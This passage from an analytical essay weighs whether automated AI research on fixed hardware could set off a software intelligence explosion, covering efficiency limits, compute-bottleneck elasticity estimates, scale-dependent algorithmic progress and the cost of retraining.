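Acceleration also matters less if software is already close to the best that chips allow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates in its summary that software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude on fixed hardware before reaching physical limits. The essay's detailed estimate is about 12.

The first five orders of magnitude come from a comparison with people. Forethought estimates that human learning takes about 10^24 operations, and assumes that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10^29. That AI would be 100,000 times less efficient at learning than a person, so at least that much improvement should be physically possible. The other seven or so orders of magnitude are Forethought's guess at how far learning efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain. If capability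 keeps rising with effective compute as it has recently, the total improvement would produce about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. What the extra efficiency would achieve therefore still depends on the slope of the curve.

The evidence for this is uneven. Human learning shows that the first part is possible, though not that anyone could find the methods. The size of that part depends on how much compute it would take to train a system that doesn't yet exist. Davidson and Houlden assume 10^28 operations, which reduces the gap with human learning to about four orders of magnitude. They add possible gains from better data and better learning algorithms, admit to "a fair amount of guesswork", and estimate a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They also report the much more sceptical view of Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last beyond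 one order of magnitude.

The strongest reason to expect plenty of room for improvement comes from Eth and Davidson, who remark that humans are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science. It would be a coincidence if the limit on intelligence were only slightly above the human level. This makes a very low limit unlikely, but it doesn't favor 12 orders of magnitude of improvement over six.

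A distant limit on software efficiency can slow progress long before software reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is 40 doublings away, or 12 orders of magnitude, r drops to 1 after fewer than seven doublings, when software is only about a hundred times as efficient as at the start. Progress then stops accelerating and continues well beyond that point at a declining pace. With λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of three months, the doubling time never falls below about 2.3 months, and ten doublings take 25 months instead of the 22 they would take if r stayed at 1.2.

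Davidson and Houlden say this way of lowering r could be too aggressive or too conservative. Using it, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that software alone would compress more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. They don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

### Patel's case that AI research suits automation

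All of these calculations assume that AI can do the research. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, doubted until recently that this would happen soon. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects superintelligence by 2030.

Progress in mathematics changed his mind. In 2024, by his account, models could barely solve any problems in a high-school contest. In 2025 they could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the Navier–Stokes result followed in 2026. Ord has pointed out that these systems have automated proofs, but that there is very little evidence so far that they can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel grants that progress has been lopsided, but he thinks this matters much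 less for AI research. Mathematicians want to understand mathematics, so working through a long list of arbitrary conjectures has limited value to them. AI companies mostly want a recipe that works, even if no one can explain it, so they could gain a great deal from trying many arbitrary ideas.

His example is the Transformer, published in 2017. Many researchers had already seen the promise of its central mechanism, attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of a text. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If he is right, persistence and wide reading might have been enough. But Douglas knows which of the ideas available in 2015 turned out to be worth combining. An AI working then would have had to try a great many combinations that led nowhere.

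Cindy Wu objected that improving a score is the easy part of AI research and that most of the work is defining scores a system can't game. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns to predict text, already has such a score in the loss on text the model hasn't seen. This loss is the vertical axis of a scaling law, so an AI researcher can check whether a new method shifts the curve by training with it and measuring the loss. He suggests other tests for general intelligence, such as how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that good learning methods tend to spread to other tasks, as the Transformer did when it was built for translation and later proved useful for generating images.

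Patel's answer works better for pretraining than for AI research in general. A lower loss is easy to verify, but it is only loosely related to what people want from AI, and many of his other tests would take much longer to run.

Wu also argued that much of the difficulty lies in getting the right data. Patel replies with a study in which he and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, examined text collections and network architectures from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better architectures did. The data had improved mainly because researchers had learned to filter text and generate synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without experts in other fields. Better data is therefore another way to shift a scaling curve.

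Patel's argument is mostly about L, the research labour in the equation for software progress. He gives reasons to think that AI could supply that labour. His claim that many useful ideas have yet to be combined also suggests that β is low for now, but we can't infer from it how quickly β would rise once a million AI researchers had tried the obvious combinations.

### The evidence still missing

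The algebra shows what follows if r exceeds 1, but nobody has established that r does. After allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between about 0.5 and 2. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought accordingly put the probability of acceleration at about 50 percent in March 2025 and 60 percent that August. These estimates are reasons to take an explosion seriously, but they leave a large chance that progress would slow after the initial jump.

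The equation also has no term for the compute used in research. AI researchers have had more compute every year, and Eth and Davidson call this perhaps the most notable way their argument could fail. Some of the progress they credit to researchers may have come from being able to run more experiments each year. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes the worry that, on a fixed stock of chips, progress will slow once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can.

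METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and there is a similar disagreement about why. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, some sceptics think the real cause is that the company's spending on compute has grown even faster. Patel's own research also needed compute. He and Han spent perhaps as much as $100,000 on chips to find that data had mattered more than architecture.

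## The counter-reply that automated research must still pay for experiments

An AI looking for a better training method needs compute to test its ideas, because people can rarely tell in advance which changes to a neural network will help. It also needs compute to train a new model with the changes that work. Sceptics of a software-driven intelligence explosion therefore argue that shifting the scaling curve itself requires compute. If automated researchers can't avoid this requirement, a million of them sharing a fixed stock of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

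### How laboratories divide their compute

At the few companies with usable figures, experiments and other preparatory work cost much more than the final training runs. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, based on press reports about documents the company had shown to investors. The total combines $3 billion for training and $2 billion for research, because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates the two. Epoch AI inferred the $2 billion from the $1 billion that OpenAI recorded as that year's share of a research cost spread over several years.

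About $500 million of this, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models OpenAI never released. The estimate is rough. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by the length of the run and the hourly rent per chip, which gives about $130 million using low values for all three and about $1.2 billion using high values.

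Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the analysis for two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before going public. Final runs took 12.3 percent of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. Epoch AI concludes that such companies still have to pay for experiments even though they borrow from the leaders. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that companies behind the frontier can skip most experiments by copying what works, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

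These figures are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation, because they fail, need debugging and leave chips idle more often than a final run does. The figures also reflect only what companies choose to buy at current prices. A bakery that spends most of its money on ovens might still get much more bread from the same ovens if it had better bakers. Predicting what a million AI researchers could do with today's chips requires knowing how easily research labour can replace experiment compute.

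### A formula with a ceiling

Economists often describe this kind of replacement with a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [wK^ρ + (1 − w)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is research labour and w is the weight of compute relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^w × L^(1−w), and extra labour always helps, though less and less. If σ is below 1, the two inputs are complements, and whichever is scarce limits progress.

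The limit comes from the exponent ρ. Suppose compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights, and compute stays fixed. When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour L grows, so only the compute term is left and the rate of progress Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). With ρ at −0.2 this is 2^5, so progress can become at most 32 times as fast, however many researchers there are and however well they think.

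| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times the labour | Speed with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Small changes in σ greatly change the ceiling. Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, was told that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, the ceiling would range from about 2 to about 100.

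Researchers at Epoch AI based their sceptical case on an estimate from American manufacturing, where σ between labour and capital is about 0.7, or ρ about −0.4. They argued that a value this low would end any software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure where the "tenfold" came from, but the formula gives a similar figure. At the start, one percent more labour raises research output by 0.5 percent. Once labour has grown tenfold, one percent more raises it by only 0.28 percent. This elasticity multiplies λ in the equation for the self-improvement loop, so the loop keeps accelerating only if r is above 1/0.28, or about 3.5, which is higher than most estimates of r.

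An acceleration can therefore end well before progress reaches its ceiling. Near the ceiling, the only remaining change is that ideas get harder to find, so if β is 0.5, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 41 percent longer than the one before.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Factories may be a poor guide to AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ for AI laboratories, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu describe this as the first such estimate.

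Whitfill and Wu first work out how the condition for explosive improvement depends on σ, assuming that AI can do all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. If σ is above 1, algorithms improve explosively when λ is greater than β, which is the condition r > 1 from the purely software argument. If σ is exactly 1, λ multiplied by labour's weight in research must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any help from AI.

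Their method relies on prices. A company that minimizes its research costs will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to pay, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay, a company with σ at 0 keeps the same amount of compute per researcher. With σ at 1, it uses ten times as much, so the split of its budget between compute and pay doesn't change. With σ at 2.58, it uses about 380 times as much.

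Whitfill and Wu got the figure of 2.58 when they measured compute in arithmetic operations. Compute had become much cheaper relative to pay, and the companies had responded by using far more of it per employee. By this estimate, research labour and compute can easily replace each other, and a fixed stock of chips would not stop an explosion.

As the best models get larger, a laboratory may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra frontier experiments.

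The result reverses because frontier experiments became more expensive relative to pay over the period, while operations became cheaper. If operations become ten times cheaper while training runs grow a hundredfold, an experiment the size of a training run costs ten times as much as before. A company that could easily replace such experiments with researchers would have moved its budget towards staff, but in the data the share going to staff fell. That fall suggests that the input was a good substitute for labour if it is measured in operations, but that companies couldn't do without it if it is measured in experiments, since they kept paying for it as it became more expensive.

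The frontier-experiment estimate depends on an assumption about research compute, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly record of it. The Information had reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the data can't show what happens when it changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. It would be unaffected if the ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, but it would be distorted if the true ratio had drifted over the decade.

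The estimate based on operations has better data behind it but isn't very stable either. It falls to 1.49 with only the data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1. With equal weights, it would imply a ceiling of roughly 300 times today's speed, although its margin of error includes 1. The frontier-experiment estimate stays below zero in the same two checks.

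Choosing between the two counts is difficult. Accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if operations were the right unit. But the data come from only four companies, and the method treats all labour as equally good, so it can't capture the effect of smarter or faster researchers.

Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Eth, Davidson and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, call the evidence on compute mixed in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, but they don't think anyone knows yet whether experiments need this.

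### Davidson's case for a weaker bottleneck

Davidson expects σ to be closer to 1 in AI research than in manufacturing. One of his reasons is that economists usually estimate σ from data in which the labour-to-capital ratio varied by about a factor of two. A software explosion would raise research labour by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ceiling, but it doesn't favour either side, since the true relationship could also flatten sooner than the formula does.

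Davidson adds that studies covering longer periods find higher values of σ. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms struggle at first to use a sudden increase in labour and later invent ways of working that suit it. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. But they would have to find out which new ways of working are better, and that may itself take experiments.

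The manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, whereas automated researchers would get smarter and faster too. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, ρ can't be as low as −0.4, because better people alone would push progress past the ceiling of 5.7. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and they don't cover researchers better than the best humans.

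Davidson also uses the ceilings to argue against the low estimates of σ. He finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent labour would speed up progress on today's chips by less than 10 times, and he has some doubts about any ceiling below 30. He bases this on conversations with AI researchers and on thinking through how abundant labour could save compute.

For example, it could write more efficient code. In their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that the main training runs at MiniMax and Z.ai use 15 to 35 percent of the arithmetic the chips could perform. If so, perfect code would get roughly three to seven times as much arithmetic out of each chip. Experiments probably use the chips less fully, leaving more room for improvement. Once the chips are fully used, further gains have to come from methods that need less arithmetic.

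Abundant labour could also choose experiments better and stop the unpromising ones early. Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems are already better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. But if one experiment in ten leads to an improvement, even perfect foresight would raise the yield at most tenfold. Combined with better code, that might still make the same chips 30 or more times as productive. A gain of this size would make research much faster for a while, but self-improvement would keep accelerating only if the savings kept growing.

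Davidson seems to give most weight to the reply that progress needs only one route that avoids large experiments. Developers might improve the programs around a model, or use its output to produce better training data. The constant-elasticity formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, whereas he thinks the most productive route might be enough. However, these routes also use chips. Comparing two programs around a model requires running the model on many tasks with each, and the automated researchers that Eth and Davidson describe need the same chips to run.

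Davidson concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He thinks the exact value within this range hardly matters until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula gives a noticeable difference at 1,000-fold, where progress is 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 and only 10 times as fast if ρ is −0.2. In May 2025 he put the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40 percent. An explosion here meant that effective training compute would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

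### Small runs that predict large ones

Smaller experiments are a more promising way to save compute than better code or better choices, because the savings have no obvious limit. Scaling laws make small experiments useful. If the loss falls along a smooth curve, researchers can train a few small models with each of the old and new methods, extend both curves, and estimate which method would do better in a large run. DeepMind relied on small runs when it designed Chinchilla.

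So the same regularity that Ord reads as a sign of steep compute requirements also reduces the compute that research needs. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a laboratory that has as much compute for research as for its frontier training run. It can run only one experiment at full size, but if it can extrapolate accurately from smaller experiments, it can instead run a thousand at a thousandth of the size.

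However, extrapolation from small experiments can go wrong, as it did when Kaplan's curves overstated the value of model size relative to data. It also fails for any algorithm whose benefit appears only at large scale.

Learning from runs a thousandth the size of frontier runs gives only a one-time saving in compute. If frontier runs become a hundred times larger and useful experiments have to stay at a thousandth of their size, each experiment needs a hundred times as much compute as before. Small experiments can remove the bottleneck only if the smallest useful one keeps shrinking relative to frontier runs as those runs grow. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly produce better extrapolation methods, and automated researchers could work on that problem too.

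Davidson argues that over the past decade, the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's total supply of AI compute. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run must therefore have fallen, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. This counts against the view that the field as a whole strictly needs such experiments to progress. But the number of researchers was also growing, and an individual company could keep running as many near-frontier experiments as before by raising its research budget along with its training budget.

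### When better algorithms make experiments cheaper

The ceilings in the table assume that the supply of experiments stays fixed while AI labour multiplies. Davidson objects that better algorithms would increase both. If a new method trains the same model with half the compute, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of that kind with the same chips.

To see what this does to the loop, one has to follow research over time as well as at one moment. The equation for software progress in the previous section comes from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from the same model, and then add experiment compute as an input that could weaken the feedback from more capable AI to better algorithms. The constant-elasticity formula can go inside Jones's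 equation in place of labour alone:

growth rate of A = F^λ / A^β

F is the research effort that the formula gives for a particular number of experiments and amount of labour. Suppose the chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A and a number of useful experiments proportional to A^δ. The exponent δ measures how strongly improvements in algorithms reduce the compute needed for each useful experiment.

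If δ is 1, doubling A doubles both experiments and labour. Research effort also doubles, because doubling both inputs in the constant-elasticity formula doubles the output. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), and progress accelerates if r is above 1. The elasticity of substitution doesn't affect this result. Even if labour could never replace an experiment, there would be no bottleneck, since the two would grow together.

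If δ is 0, the number of useful experiments does not grow. With σ below 1, F then approaches its ceiling, and progress slows whenever β is above 0. If δ is between 0 and 1, experiments eventually become the scarce input and F grows only as fast as A^δ. Acceleration then requires δ × r to be greater than 1, which means δ must be above 0.83 if r is 1.2, or above 0.5 if r is 2.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, as before, then r is 1.2. When δ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the last. When σ is below 1, each doubling eventually takes about 15 percent longer than the last if δ is 0.5, and about 41 percent longer if δ is 0.

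Davidson's argument implies that δ is close to 1. Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiment model implies that it is 0, because they expect better algorithms to raise the effective compute of experiments and of frontier runs by the same proportion. If better algorithms let a laboratory run twice as many of last year's experiments, they also double the effective compute of a frontier run, so the number of experiments the laboratory can run at the new frontier stays the same.

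Both descriptions can be right, depending on how a laboratory uses its efficiency gains. If it keeps reproducing models of the same ability with less compute, its experiments also need less compute, and it can run more and more copies of the same AI researcher. If it uses each gain to train a more capable model, its frontier experiments take as much compute as before. Software could therefore become rapidly more efficient at a fixed level of ability while progress towards more capable models still depended on the supply of chips. A laboratory might also first build up a huge workforce of AI researchers and then use it to search for more capable models.

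Even at a fixed level of ability, δ might be below 1. Experiments consist largely of training models, while AI systems that do research are trained models being run. A method that reduces the compute needed to run models, such as a faster way to generate text, therefore adds researchers without reducing the compute needed for training experiments in the same proportion. Recent theory hasn't settled how to treat this difference. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes gains in efficiency from gains in capability, but its model covers only the replacement of human labour by AI labour and leaves a full account of experiment compute for later research.

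### How one could measure the bottleneck

Whitfill and Wu plan randomised trials to measure σ. A trial could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute, which would avoid inferring σ from prices and companies' choices. The teams might all work for a month on lowering the loss of a small language model with a fixed training budget. Some would get standard amounts of both labour and compute, while others would get ten times the labour, ten times the compute, or ten times both.

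A trial could test whether extra labour helps more when compute is plentiful. With equal weights and σ at 1, ten times the labour makes research 3.2 times as productive whether compute is scarce or plentiful. With σ at 0.5, it makes research only 1.8 times as productive on the standard compute budget but 5.5 times as productive on the larger one. A trial could probably detect a difference that large.

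It would be much harder to tell a σ of 0.83 from a σ of 1. At 0.83, the extra labour would raise output 2.8 times with scarce compute and 3.6 times with plentiful compute, and results could easily differ between teams by more than that gap. But the difference matters with a million times the labour, when research would speed up 24 times if σ is 0.83 and 1,000 times if it is 1. AI agents would allow a wider test, since nobody has to hire them. If both inputs vary a thousandfold and σ is 0.83, extra labour raises output 10 times with scarce compute and 96 times with plentiful compute. If σ is 1, it raises output 32 times in both cases. Even then, predicting the effect of a million times the labour would require extrapolating far beyond the test.

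A trial on small models also wouldn't show whether research on frontier models needs larger experiments. To test that, a laboratory could have teams select methods using experiments of different sizes, for example a hundredth, a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of a large training run. It would then compare full-size models trained with each team's methods, though few organisations could afford those runs. If the teams with the smallest experiments chose nearly as well as the others, and continued to do so as the large runs grew, compute for experiments would be a weak bottleneck.

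Better spending records would be cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending among people, data, experiment compute and the inference compute that runs automated researchers. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures to the government and to outside auditors. With yearly figures, economists could replace Whitfill and Wu's assumed ratio of one third with each company's actual ratio, and check whether frontier experiments kept pace with training runs.

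## Whether better algorithms need larger or repeated training runs

Even if experiments took little compute, an automated laboratory would still need compute to benefit from what it found. Some improvements help much only in very large training runs. Most improvements to training also do nothing for existing models, so the laboratory's AI researchers don't get better until it trains new ones. With a fixed stock of chips, progress could stop if it required ever larger runs, whereas retraining at the same scale would only delay each round of improvement until a training run finished.

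### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain

Epoch AI's estimate that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every eight months implies a roughly 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. The estimate comes from a statistical comparison of hundreds of published language models, so it doesn't show which inventions produced the gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them by training small models with old and new methods.

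They began with ablation experiments, which swap one part of a model for an alternative and measure the change in compute needed to reach the same loss. They used a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one twenty-thousandth the size of Chinchilla.

No single change saved much compute. The largest gain came from a newer way of rescaling the signals that pass between the network's layers, which made training 1.87 times as efficient. A modern optimizer made it 1.67 times as efficient, a newer way of encoding each token's position in the text made it 1.44 times as efficient, and a newer activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) made it 1.17 times as efficient. The choice of learning-rate schedule changed efficiency by less than 5 percent.

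Four changes separate the modern Transformer in these experiments from one built roughly as in 2017. Multiplying their individual effects predicts a 3.55-fold gain in efficiency, but the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work far worse than in a Model T. Testing inventions one at a time can therefore exaggerate what each contributed.

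Before the Transformer, the leading design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. At this small scale, switching from an LSTM to a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient.

Three other kinds of progress were hard to test on such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, contribute a factor of about 2, better data about 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6. Including these brings the total to about 76 and leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

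### An advantage that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a scaling curve to each design. As in the Chinchilla formula, they subtracted a floor from the loss and found that the remaining loss falls as a power of training compute.

| Design | Exponent | Compute needed to halve the gap |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
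| Transformer, roughly as in 2017 | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

All three slopes are flatter than Chinchilla's. Gundlach and colleagues point out that the Chinchilla study used different data and a different tokenizer, and that a more comparable study found slopes close to their own.

The LSTM's curve is flatter than the Transformer's, so the gap between them widens as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. If the curves continue in the same way, the factor would have been about 77 at the scale of 2017 training runs.

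Ord claims that better algorithms have lowered only the constant in the scaling law and left the exponent unchanged. The move to Transformers is an exception, since it seems to have changed the exponent. Later improvements to the Transformer barely changed it, which fits his claim better.

Chinchilla's recipe for dividing compute between model size and data also became more valuable with scale. Kaplan's earlier advice was nearly right for the small models he tested, but it became more wasteful as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the new recipe was worth a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023, but they used Hoffmann's original constants. With the corrected constants, the same calculation gives about 2.4.

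For 2023 they assume a training run of 1.3 × 10^22 operations. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to Transformers improves efficiency by a factor of 352, Chinchilla's recipe by 3.7 and everything else by about 2.6, for a total of roughly 3,360. That is 11.7 doublings, more than 10 of which come from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on scale. Epoch AI's figure of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large.

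The yearly rate of progress therefore depends on the size of the run. For runs at the 2023 scale, efficiency grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. For runs of 10^16 operations, it grew about 20-fold over the whole period, or by a factor of 1.3 a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite higher rates from the same research, 2.5 a year at the frontier and 1.5 at small scale. By Gundlach's comparison, Moore's law gives a 32-fold gain in ten years, so people training very small models may have gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

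### How far to trust the extrapolation

The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips. The largest run used roughly 2 × 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves to about 65,000 times as much compute. An extrapolation that long makes the result very sensitive to small errors in the slopes. When Gundlach and colleagues kept the curves fixed at 10^16 operations and changed the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the total gain varied from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a range that includes Epoch AI's estimate.

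The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. They note that researchers long believed an older optimizer was inherently worse for training Transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap. Similar tuning might steepen the LSTM's curve.

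The experiments also leave out data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a comparison from which Patel and Han concluded that data had mattered more than architecture. Their baseline dataset was OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about nine billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newer datasets included UltraFineWeb, whose makers trained a classifier to predict which text would improve a model. A developer can switch to better text without enlarging the training run, though nobody has settled whether the benefit grows with scale.

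Even so, Epoch AI, which produced the original estimate, accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a handful of inventions that work better in large runs, or from better data. Earlier research mostly ignored both.

### Growth in compute that looks like research

Suppose nobody had invented a better algorithm after the Transformer, but training budgets had kept growing. Each year's models would still have beaten an LSTM by a wider margin than the previous year's. Someone measuring algorithmic efficiency against LSTMs would have recorded steady progress, even though all of it came from increased compute.

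Gundlach and colleagues work through a similar case with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, all built in the same way and trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. If the benefit of an algorithm depends on scale, then algorithmic efficiency A has no single value, because it depends on the level of capability and on the older method used for comparison.

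This weakens any forecast that attributes all past growth in A to researchers, because some of that growth would have stopped if training runs had stopped getting larger. However, an AI restricted to today's chips could still improve faster than the slow rate found for runs of 10^16 operations, because today's training runs are already enormous. If the AI discovered something as good as the Transformer, it would get the large-scale benefit immediately, without more chips. At the 2023 scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers was worth a factor of 352, and GPT-4's training run was already more than a thousand times larger than the one in that calculation.

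Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* says the finding could plausibly form part of an argument "either for or against" a software intelligence explosion, depending on one's other assumptions. It treats the finding as only weak evidence that past progress is a bad guide to future progress.

Scale also affects whether anyone finds such an algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the best methods for large runs may look unimpressive in small ones, or even make small models worse. Their own work is somewhat reassuring, because they detected the Transformer's steeper slope with a few days of low-cost computing. But they knew which design to examine, and an AI searching through thousands of new designs would not.

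### A model in which algorithms need compute to match

Effective compute, A × T, counts a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as equal to a doubling of training compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme alternative:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C stands for capability, not compute, and T stands for training compute. The term min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, so improving algorithms beyond what the available compute can support does not help.

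Suppose T is 100. If A is 50, capability is 50 × 100, or 5,000. Raising A to 100 doubles capability to 10,000, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the smaller of A and T is still 100. Better algorithms alone can never raise capability above T². If T then rises to 1,000 as well, capability reaches 1,000,000, so ten times the compute has increased capability a hundredfold.

The example also shows how a standard way of measuring algorithmic progress can mislead. Researchers usually can't observe A directly, so they infer it from the capability that compute doesn't explain, in the simplest version by dividing C by T. If C really equals min(A, T) × T and A far exceeds T, then C/T equals T. If T grew fourfold a year, researchers using this method would report that algorithms were improving fourfold a year, even if nobody was working on them.

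In such a world, automating AI research on fixed chips would produce a short burst of progress that stopped once A reached T, however high the returns to research were. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim that the real world is like this, but they do say that Gundlach's results conclusively rule out the ordinary formula. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from curves fitted to such small models, especially since most of the effect comes from a single change of architecture.

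They also suggest how someone who expects an intelligence explosion could reply. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because compute was growing. A laboratory that expects ten times as many chips in two years has good reason to look for methods that will use them well. It has much less reason to look for methods that get more out of a small run, and no reason to look for a design it will never have the compute to train or even test. If the supply of chips stopped growing, or if an AI had to improve itself on a fixed supply, research could shift to methods that suit the compute available. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change.

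There is some evidence that algorithms can keep improving without ever-larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms reduced the training time needed to reach a fixed target, GPT-2's loss, by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year.

However, university researchers have never had much compute, so they have always had a reason to improve small runs. Yet Gundlach and colleagues found a gain of only about 20 times in eleven years at 10^16 operations. The reply supports a fast explosion only if AI researchers would do much better on small runs than human researchers have.

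### What it costs to install an improvement

Even if a new architecture or a better mix of training text works at the present scale, developers still have to train a new model to use it, and training a leading model takes about three months. Tom Davidson examined this delay in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note.

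Davidson's main idea is that a laboratory can choose how to spend a gain in efficiency. Suppose a training run takes three months, and a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model. The laboratory can still train for three months and get a more capable model, with twice the effective compute, or it can train an equally capable model on the same chips in six weeks. If it sometimes chooses the shorter run, training times can fall as research speeds up.

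He first considers research without any retraining. Using his central estimates, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though he thinks the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. He then adds a training run after each round of research. To halve the length of the whole cycle, the laboratory has to halve both the research time and the training time. Five doublings speed up the research, and the laboratory uses a sixth to halve the training time. Progress still accelerates, but its pace doubles after six doublings in efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

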